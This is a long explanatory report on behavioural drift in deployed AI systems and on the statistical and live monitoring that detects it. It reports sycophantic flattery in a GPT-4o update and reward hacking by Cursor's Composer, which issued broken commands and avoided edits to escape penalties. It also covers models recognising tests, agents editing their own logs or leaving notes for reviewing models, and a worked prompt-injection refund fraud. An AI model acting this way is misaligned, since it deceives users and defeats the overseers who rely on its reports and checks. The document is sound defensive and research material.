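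θₜ₊₁ = 10 + *e*θₜ

If *e* = 0.5 and the shop starts with no vouchers, the offers go £10, £15, £17.50, £18.75 and so on, approaching £20. For any *e* between −1 and 1, they approach £10/(1 − *e*), and the gap between the offer and that value is multiplied by *e* each round. If *e* = 1, the offer rises by £10 every round for ever. If *e* = 1.2, the offers go £10, £22, £36.40, £53.68 and so on, rising by more each round.

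A monitor could miss the problem even when the offers settle. With *e* = 0.5, the offer rises by £5, then £2.50, then £1.25. Anyone who compares each round only with the last would see the increases shrinking, although the offer is approaching double its first value.

Perdomo and colleagues found a general condition under which retraining settles. Let θ now stand for all of a model's adjustable numbers, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying it. At each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise its average loss, or error, on the data that the previous version produced. The result uses three quantities:

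- ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
- γ is a minimum amount of upward curvature. It must be above zero, so that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point (mathematicians call this strong convexity).

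If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ/β = 1. In the voucher example, ε is the size of *e*, so the condition is |*e*| < 1, as before. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases showing that retraining may never settle if any one of these assumptions fails.

At a stable point, retraining gives back the same model, but another model might have a smaller error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, an example that can be recast as a bank predicting defaults. Half of the bank's borrowers have a 70% risk of default and half have a 30% risk. Each prediction moves a borrower's true risk further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. For the riskier half, predicting 75% is stable, since it moves the true risk from 70% to 75%. Predicting 83% would be too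 high, since it would move the true risk to only about 77%, but the average squared error would fall slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because the outcomes would be more predictable. A bank that aimed only for the smallest error would therefore cause more of its riskier borrowers to default.

The theorem does not guarantee that a chatbot will settle, because it assumes that the loss forms a single bowl as the model's weights vary, and a neural network's loss does not. It also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, but customers who remember last month's vouchers may respond differently to the same model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights, which is closer to what people can react to. A developer could still estimate users' response directly by changing the assistant's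 behaviour for a small group and measuring how much their requests change.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of user feedback changing a model in a way its developer didn't want. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals to train such updates. This one added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

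OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made these effects worse.

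Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI decided to trust those results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded.

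OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could tell something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the metrics look good.

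It is less certain how much the thumbs signal was to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only that signal. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

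The fault came in a single release on a known date, and OpenAI still had the previous version. If the same change had built up over three months of continual learning, the company would first have had to decide which day's model to restore.

### Do leading models learn during use at all?

A reasonable objection to CodeBot is that leading models don't work like this. Barez himself writes that continual learning at scale has not reached them and may be a long way off. One remaining obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. As late as October 2026, Chen, Feng and colleagues wrote that language models' weights typically stay fixed after deployment.

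The objection holds for most chatbots' weights but not for their notes, and Shao and colleagues found large changes in behaviour from notes alone. Some developers also release new versions very often. Cursor's Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company trains the model on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day.

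Cursor now does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that uses reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good results. The company collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. In a comparison of versions among users, edits by the trained version were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

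A version of Composer does not change while people use it, and Cursor tests each version, so Composer is still a series of releases. But for an outside evaluator, the difference from continual learning is small, because an institute that took four weeks to examine one version could finish its report more than 130 versions later.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

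Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because people trying to get work done will complain, whereas a simulated test records only a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Both faults they describe support the first claim, since each got in the way of the user's work. But that claim doesn't hold in every case, because users in the GPT-4o trial liked the faulty version.

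*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) goes further and argues that a deployed system should decide when and how to update without human intervention, as long as it still receives a signal of how well it is doing. Otherwise, its performance decays between retrainings. The case is persuasive for something like a heating controller, which can measure the room's temperature. But a coding assistant gets no comparable signal when it wrongly helps someone write malware, because the user is satisfied.

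### Ways to limit drift

Barez lists four possible remedies and says that none is fully developed. The first is a limit on drift, which would require a new evaluation whenever a system moved more than a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. A limit could miss large changes if it compared each update only with the previous version. If the shop accepts any update that scores no more than one point below the previous version, 50 updates that each lose half a point will all pass, and the assistant will have lost 25 points. At one update every five hours, that would take about ten days.

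In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied software that plans the path of a self-driving car. Over 12 runs of one such program, updates lowered its score in simulated driving compared with the deployed version, and the loss persisted. A standard measure of forgetting showed no change because it compares the final program with the program just after it learned each task, so it misses damage done by the learning itself. Li and colleagues therefore judge every update against the deployed version.

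The limit also needs a way of measuring distance. Weights are easy to compare, but two models with nearly identical weights may answer an important question differently. Comparing answers is more relevant, but it covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Barez hopes that researchers will learn to identify the parts of a network that produce refusals and check them after each update, but researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking such parts through training. Even a good measure can detect a change late if behaviour shifts suddenly, as it did in the refund simulation.

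Barez's second proposal, detailed logs of what a system learned, would help people find causes. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing training outputs that contained the words with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. But OpenAI had first measured the rise in goblins months earlier, after releasing GPT-5.1, so the diagnosis wasn't quick even with the records. Even with a list of everything that went into a model, people still have to work out which item changed its behaviour.

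A third approach is to separate the parts that learn from the parts that must stay stable. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, already does this by adding a small set of trainable weights to a fixed model. Titans, a design from Google, attaches a memory module that updates its own weights during use while the main model stays fixed. If something goes wrong, an operator can in principle remove the added part and return to the tested model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the news site Transformer that systems with several learning parts can become very hard to control because it is unclear which part is making the mistakes (*Teaching AI to learn*, early 2026).

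Keeping what a system learns separate from its stable parts makes the learning easier to undo, but it doesn't keep behaviour safe in the meantime. In the experiment with Qwen3-Coder, the whole model stayed fixed, and refusals still fell by 45 percentage points once the agent had its notes. The separation was weaker in the goblin case. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but the model used the same weights with and without that personality, and mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both modes.

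The fourth proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators watch a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Some regulators already approve planned changes in advance, but nobody can list everything a chatbot will learn from its users. Watching every user's version is as impractical as testing every one, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest studying how systems change before release. The shop could run many copies of its assistant through months of simulated customer conversations, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy. It could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a live assistant's behaviour will change.

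Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail because tiny differences between two copies may grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. They also note that all the copies may settle into good behaviour while some rare sequence of conversations, which nobody simulated, leads to bad behaviour that persists. Good runs therefore can't rule out a danger, though a single bad run proves that one exists. If 1,000 simulated copies all turn out well, the calculation used for the shop's test questions shows that about 0.3% of copies could still go wrong, which is 3,000 in a million. This figure also assumes that the simulated customers resemble the real ones.

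Developers could make prediction easier by limiting how much a system learns before someone checks it, or by pausing or reversing the learning when a monitor can no longer predict the result. Pausing works only if the monitor detects the problem in time, and a monitor tuned to the released version may become outdated as the system changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that these measures are voluntary, and that market pressure and concern for reputation may persuade some developers but not all.

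## Statistical methods for detecting a change in behaviour

The online shop can look for changes in its assistant by asking it the same test questions every week or by checking a sample of real conversations. Because the test questions stay the same, a real change in the score must come from the system or from whoever marks the answers. But the test will miss a fault that affects only other kinds of question. A sample of real conversations covers what customers actually ask, but its score also changes when customers ask different things, and nobody has written the right answers in advance.

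Both methods had problems at Anthropic in 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers on 5 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. At the 0.8% rate, a run of 1,000 test questions would have sent about eight to the wrong servers. Even if half of those had failed as a result, the score would have dropped by only 0.4 percentage points. The live conversations contained better evidence, but privacy controls limited which of them engineers could read.

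### Setting up a monitor

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring as statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a machine is going out of adjustment. A shop monitoring its AI system this way would choose a measure, record a baseline, set a threshold, take samples at regular intervals, test each against the baseline, and investigate when a result crosses the threshold. After an alarm, it might call in a human reviewer or suspend one feature.

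A narrow measure can reveal a fault that an overall score would hide. One example is the share of improper requests, such as refunds the policy excludes, that the assistant correctly refuses. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the decline, but one that pooled all topics never did, however many answers were checked.

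A baseline is an estimate, and testing more requests makes it more precise. If the assistant wrongly grants 2 of 100 improper requests, its true failure rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. With 20 failures in 1,000, the range narrows to between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The shop should also record the model version, instructions, settings and marking rules, or it won't know what it is comparing later results with.

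A deliberate change of model calls for a new baseline. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this on a system with a target miss rate of 10%. After a switch to a smaller model, the miss rate was 9.9% with fresh calibration data and 16.4% with the old model's data. The operator should also keep the old baseline, because a series of small declines can otherwise go unnoticed.

The threshold depends on how large a change matters and how many false alarms the staff can investigate. The shop should choose it before seeing new results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can make almost any result look alarming or reassuring.

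### Comparing two periods

Suppose the assistant correctly refused 98% of improper requests in its first month, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 96%, which would double the failure rate. The shop accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens (the power).

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true refusal rates in the two periods, and *n* the number of improper requests checked in each. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard error of √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*]. At the 5% level, the shop raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. For 80% of results to pass that line, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.02 and solving for *n* gives

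*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

The shop needs 1,140 improper requests in each period. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, 20,000 conversations a day contain 20 of them, so each period has to last 57 days. Detecting a fall half as large, from 98% to 97%, would take about 3,820 requests per period.

Suppose the assistant refuses 1,117 of 1,140 requests in the first period and 1,094 of 1,140 in the second. The fall is 2.0 percentage points, or 2.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large only about 0.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. With 200 requests per period, the same percentages would differ by only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. That result would be poor evidence that the assistant was stable, because a test with so few requests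 has only about a 22% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty attempts by one persistent customer provide less information than fifty by different people. If the shop uses fixed questions, it can compare the earlier and later answers to each one. This usually takes fewer cases because differences in difficulty between questions no longer add to the variation.

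### Checking again and again

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single check. If the shop makes 20 independent checks and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. These could be 20 weekly checks of one measure or one check of each of 20 measures.

Li found the same problem with rerunning a test at the 5% significance level on recent data whenever a new result arrives, which the paper calls the industry's default practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change happened.

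A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the checks. With 20 checks, testing each at the 0.25% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. This requires a larger sample, about 2,170 requests per period instead of 1,140 to detect the fall from 98% to 96%.

This correction requires the shop to know how many checks it will make. Li uses another method, which lets the shop check after every result. Suppose the shop starts with £1 and bets that the system will fail on each improper request. Its money doubles after a failure and it loses about 2% of its money after a correct refusal. If the failure rate is still 2%, the bet is fair and the money stays level on average. In that case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money will ever reach £20 to one in 20, however often the shop checks. If the failure rate is 4% from the start, the money reaches £20 after roughly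 400 requests on average. A later change takes longer to detect because the earlier bets have lost money, so monitors for long-running systems keep starting new bets.

### Adding up small differences

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, also accumulates evidence over time. It keeps a running total of how far results exceed the baseline:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

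Here *t* is the day and *x*ₜ is that day's measurement, such as the number of failures in 100 improper requests. The baseline average is *m*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the increase worth detecting. The total *S*ₜ starts at zero, and taking the maximum with zero keeps it from going negative, so a run of good days can't hide later failures. The shop raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*.

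Suppose a larger shop checks 100 improper requests a day. Its baseline is two failures a day and it wants to detect a rise to four, so *m* = 2 and *k* = 1. It sets *h* = 5. The failure rate doubles at the start of day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, *x*ₜ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *x*ₜ − *m* − *k* | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
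| Running total, *S*ₜ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The total passes 5 on day 9, the fifth day after the change. No single day is remarkable, because even an unchanged assistant would have five or more failures on about one day in 20.

Lowering *h* would detect a change sooner but cause more false alarms. If requests are independent and the total is zero when the change occurs, the averages are approximately as follows.

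| Rule | Time to a false alarm | Time to detect a rise from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on any day with five or more failures | 20 days | 3 days |
| CUSUM with *h* = 3 | 90 days | 4 days |
| CUSUM with *h* = 5 | 460 days | 6 days |

Raising *h* from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about five times rarer and delays detection by two days. In general, raising *h* with this method makes false alarms much rarer for a small added delay. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proves, for its own version of the rule, that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with *h*.

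In theory, CUSUM is close to the fastest way to detect a change when false alarms are rare, but only if it uses the correct distributions for the data before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used the method to detect when a model starts making things up within an answer. A version that assumed normally distributed data took 41 tokens to react, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3.

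Thresholds may not transfer between models either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that CUSUM settings developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models detected 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations on one and 1 of 18 on the other.

### When no failure has occurred

The shop hopes never to see a failure as serious as the assistant revealing another customer's address. If it checks *n* cases and finds no such failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, known as the rule of three, simplifies the calculation used for the shop's 1,000 perfect test answers, which solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

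To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the shop would need to check 300,000 conversations and find no failures. That is every conversation from 15 days of traffic at 20,000 a day. If its checking method catches only half of such failures, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If the method catches every failure and the shop finds one, the bound is about 4.7/*n*. None of these bounds covers failures caused by a new trick that customers start using later.

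### Measuring changes in text

Refusals are easy to count, but other answers are harder to compare because a question, such as one about a late parcel, can have many good answers. One approach is to turn each answer into numbers, such as its length or the share of emotional words, and compare their distributions in two periods. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) found that simple text features and a statistical test could distinguish between language models in tests on five from OpenAI and one from Meta. Telling different models apart is probably easier than detecting a small update to one of them.

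The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a common way to compare distributions. It is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the shares of scores that fall below the same cut-off in each period. If 50% of the baseline answers have fewer than 80 words but only 30% of the new ones do, the distance is at least 0.2.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used this distance to monitor the scores of programs that label prompts as safe or harmful. Across four such programs and five kinds of shift, the monitor detected 86.8% of changes and took 39.7 inputs on average. The changes were large because the baseline prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The test therefore measured how well the monitor detected a change in the inputs rather than a drop in a program's accuracy. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent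 on a realistic mixture of traffic, unless Leong reset the thresholds using similar traffic.

Anyone who tracks a few chosen features may miss a change in the others. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses the kind of betting described above and, after each new text, updates its hypothesis about what has changed. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the reviews and quickly arrived at one about ambience. The monitor detected the change only slightly later than one set up in advance to track ambience, and 30 baseline reviews were enough to keep false alarms under control.

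A customer can check whether a provider has altered its model without reading whole answers. Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods for detecting changes, using 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. Their method averages the probabilities of the first token over ten requests before and ten after a possible change. It then shuffles the 20 results between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for asking 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for comparing longer responses. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with their method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer responses.

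Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a test that needs only the text of the reply. The test uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. At the lowest temperature, the original model gives both replies over repeated requests, while an altered model usually gives only one.

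This test achieved an AUC of 0.9 in the laboratory. In daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days, it found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model. The live trial shows that the test can find real changes, but it gives no detection rate because nobody outside the providers knows how many changes the test missed.

### Using a model as the judge

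None of these distances measures whether the answers got better or worse. Many companies use a second language model to score answers against written criteria, since people can't read them all. The provider of this judge model may replace it too, so a fall in the shop's average score could mean that the assistant got worse or that the judge got stricter.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three LLM judges score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, which the user can correct by adjusting the scale. The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was much worse. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few might not have noticed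 a problem. The average score had become more lenient, which could mislead anyone who checked only the average.

Zhang and Yang suggest scoring a fixed reference set with both versions of a judge before relying on the new one, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge ranks the items in a different order, adjusting the scale won't restore the old results, and the user must rescore everything. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the user should not adopt it. Three updates are too few to show how common each problem is, but they disprove the assumption that newer judges are always stricter.

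Li's method detects changes in the judge during use. People score a set of reference answers in advance, and the current judge keeps rescoring them. Since the answers never change, a growing gap between its scores and the human ones must come from the judge. Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers. After every fifth new answer, the judge rescored one of 200 reference answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, with a median delay of 498 answers. On summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs, with a median delay of 555.

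A stricter judge is harder to diagnose because its lower scores can set off the alarm for a worse product. When Li told the judge to mark more strictly, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. Half of those runs also contained a real decline in the product, which the shop could confirm only after repairing the judge. The number of reference answers strongly affected the method's accuracy. In another test, which used 50 reference answers and rescored one after every 20 answers, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the product.

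*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge may stop agreeing with people when the cases change. For example, a judge that marks answers about British deliveries well may be unreliable on customs duties. A fixed reference set would not reveal this, so the shop also needs people to mark some recent conversations.

### Late and missing answers

The shop may learn that a refund was wrong only when its accountant reviews the month's payments, and it may never learn that a customer acted on bad advice. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If the correct answers arrive 30 days late, a monitor that relies on them is at least 30 days behind.

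A partial solution is to combine many scores from a judge with a few from people. Suppose the judge marks 3.0% of all conversations as wrong. People check a random sample of 500 and find 4.0% wrong, while the judge marked 3.2% of the same 500. The judge's rate is about 0.8 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 3.8%. The sample has to be random because a correction based only on complaints would not apply to customers who never complained.

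The gain over human labels alone can be small. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a combined method on a model that received increasingly difficult questions. The true error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm about 220 steps later, compared with about 250 steps for human labels alone.

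### What an alarm means

A detected change may be an improvement. At the University of California, San Francisco, Zhou and colleagues monitored software that drafts doctors' notes, using records from before and after a known update. Their monitors detected the update. After it, clinicians had to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary material less often, and many of the rheumatologists using the software said the notes had improved.

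With enough data, a shop can also detect differences too small to matter. If it checked a million improper requests in each period, a fall from 98.00% to 97.95% would be statistically significant. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or refusing, and inspecting those requests. This measure can't detect a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because both outcomes are answers.

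The absence of an alarm can also mislead, particularly when the test questions are fixed. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research suspected this of Claude 4.6. Suppose the shop's assistant now refuses only 96% of improper requests from customers, but recognises half the test questions and still refuses 98% of those. The test would show a fall to only 97%, and the shop would need about 3,820 questions per period to detect it, compared with 1,140 for a fall to 96%. If the assistant recognised every test question, the test would show no fall, however many questions the shop used.

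The shop can make its test questions harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. It can also compare the refusal rate on test questions with the rate in live samples. A gap would be a reason to investigate, although it could also arise because customers ask harder questions than the testers do.

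## Watching live conversations and agent actions

Statistical tests can show that the online shop's assistant now grants 4% of improper refund requests instead of 2%, but they can't identify which refunds to stop. To find individual cases, a person or a program has to check conversations while they happen or soon afterwards. The shop has 20,000 conversations a day and a large AI provider has millions, so people can read only a tiny share of them.

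### From filter to investigator

Providers usually check live traffic in stages, because thorough checks are slow and expensive. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for a £45 refund and attaches a letter of complaint. The letter contains a message to the assistant, in white text on a white background, that the manager has approved the payment. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

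A fast filter scores the letter before the assistant answers. It has a fraction of a second, so it can do little more than recognise familiar patterns. The shop has set it to block anything that scores above 0.9 and to queue anything else above 0.2 for review. The letter scores 0.4, so the filter queues it without blocking it, and the assistant pays the refund.

A few minutes later, a larger language model reviews the queued conversation, including the assistant's command to the payment system, and flags the refund. That night, another program searches the whole day's logs and finds the same hidden line in letters from 30 accounts, most of which had scored too low to be queued. An investigator opens the case, confirms the fraud, suspends the accounts and adds the line to the patterns that the filter blocks.

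Only the filter could have stopped the first payment, but the slower checks limit how often the trick works again. Before an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the order database, the shop could make the assistant wait for the slower review.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same arrangement at AI providers. The fast check is often a probe. As a neural network processes text, its units produce numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these by its own weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. Developers set the probe's weights by training it on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The network computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation.

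Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built systems that run probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*. Anthropic's system checks the question and the answer together. Google DeepMind's checks only the question, so it can't distinguish a dangerous request the model refused from one it answered. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method.

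Both systems look for people misusing a model, but other probes look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task, and probes that detect it in real time. A model might still learn during training to cheat without producing the signal.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated stages for monitoring agents working inside the company: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, which can take longer than detection. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to end the run.

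OpenAI expects less from monitoring when the public uses its models. In the system card (safety report) for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour in large-scale public use and says there is "no substitute" for it. OpenAI values monitoring mainly because it makes misbehaviour more visible.

### What an agent's log must hold

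An investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions only from records made at the time. Those records must cover more than the text of the conversation, because the shop's assistant also looked up an order, opened a letter and sent a command to the payment system. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, along with changes to safeguards and tool access. To trace an action to an operator, an investigator also needs the log to include identifiers that other companies can match.

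| What to record | In the refund case | What an investigator can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent received, including documents and tool results | The letter with its hidden line, and the order record | What the agent was responding to |
| Every output and action, with its result | The refund command and the bank's confirmation | What the agent did and whether it worked |
| Model version, instructions and settings | The version and refund rules in force that day | Whether a recent change contributed |
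| Permissions and approvals | A £50 limit, and no approval from staff | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Times, and a session number attached to every step | One number on the chat, the look-up and the payment | The order of events, and which ones belong together |
| The agent's identity, the user it acted for and the company running it | The assistant's own credential, the customer's account and the shop | Who is answerable |

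The identifiers matter most when actions cross company boundaries. If the shop's ten agents share one password for the payment system, the bank can't tell from its records which agent paid. If the shop's assistant asks a courier's agent to collect a parcel, the courier can match its log to the shop's only if both stored the same session number. Any program can claim to be the shop's assistant, so the shop could sign each request with a cryptographic key that only it holds. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

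An agent that can edit its own log can delete evidence of what it did. Rein writes that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of traces, but he argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. Developers can send each log entry to a store that the agent can't alter. They can also include in each entry a short code computed from the previous one, so that after any later edit the codes no longer match. Rein also wants developers to treat transcripts as untrusted input, because an agent could write a note in its log addressed to the model that reviews it.

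Complete logs can be too long for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator, into a single incident involving OpenAI's agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR used AI to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and then had to wonder whether the AI's account was accurate.

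### Why most alarms are false

Serious harm is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true.

Let π be the share of sessions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. Then

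share of alarms that are true = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Because π is only one in 100,000 here, the result depends heavily on *f*. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm, while halving *f* would remove 5,000 false ones.

If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, 10,099 alarms take about 840 hours. A second automated check could make this manageable. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 89 true and 100 false alarms remain, so 47% are true and reviewing them all takes about 16 hours. However, the provider now misses 11 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of one.

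This calculation assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, and they may not be. Two language models trained on similar text might both mistake a nurse's question about overdoses for a threat. If the second check kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and only 4% of alarms would be true. The provider has to test the second check on the first one's false alarms to find the real figure, because a test on ordinary conversations would make the second check look better than it is.

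Reviewing alarms doesn't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. The provider could check a random sample of unflagged sessions, but even if it found no harm in 10,000 of them, there could still be up to about 3,000 harmful sessions in 10 million, at 95% confidence. Developers therefore also test monitors on cases they know to be harmful. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits real internal traffic. The simulations measure how well a monitor catches attacks that somebody thought of, and unanticipated attacks may be harder to spot.

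### Analysing conversations without reading them

Some problems become visible only across many conversations, but reading them would invade users' privacy. Anthropic built a system called Clio to analyse them in bulk, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (2024). It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
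2. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. A language model gives each group a title and description, again without personal details.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different users, since a small group could identify someone.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

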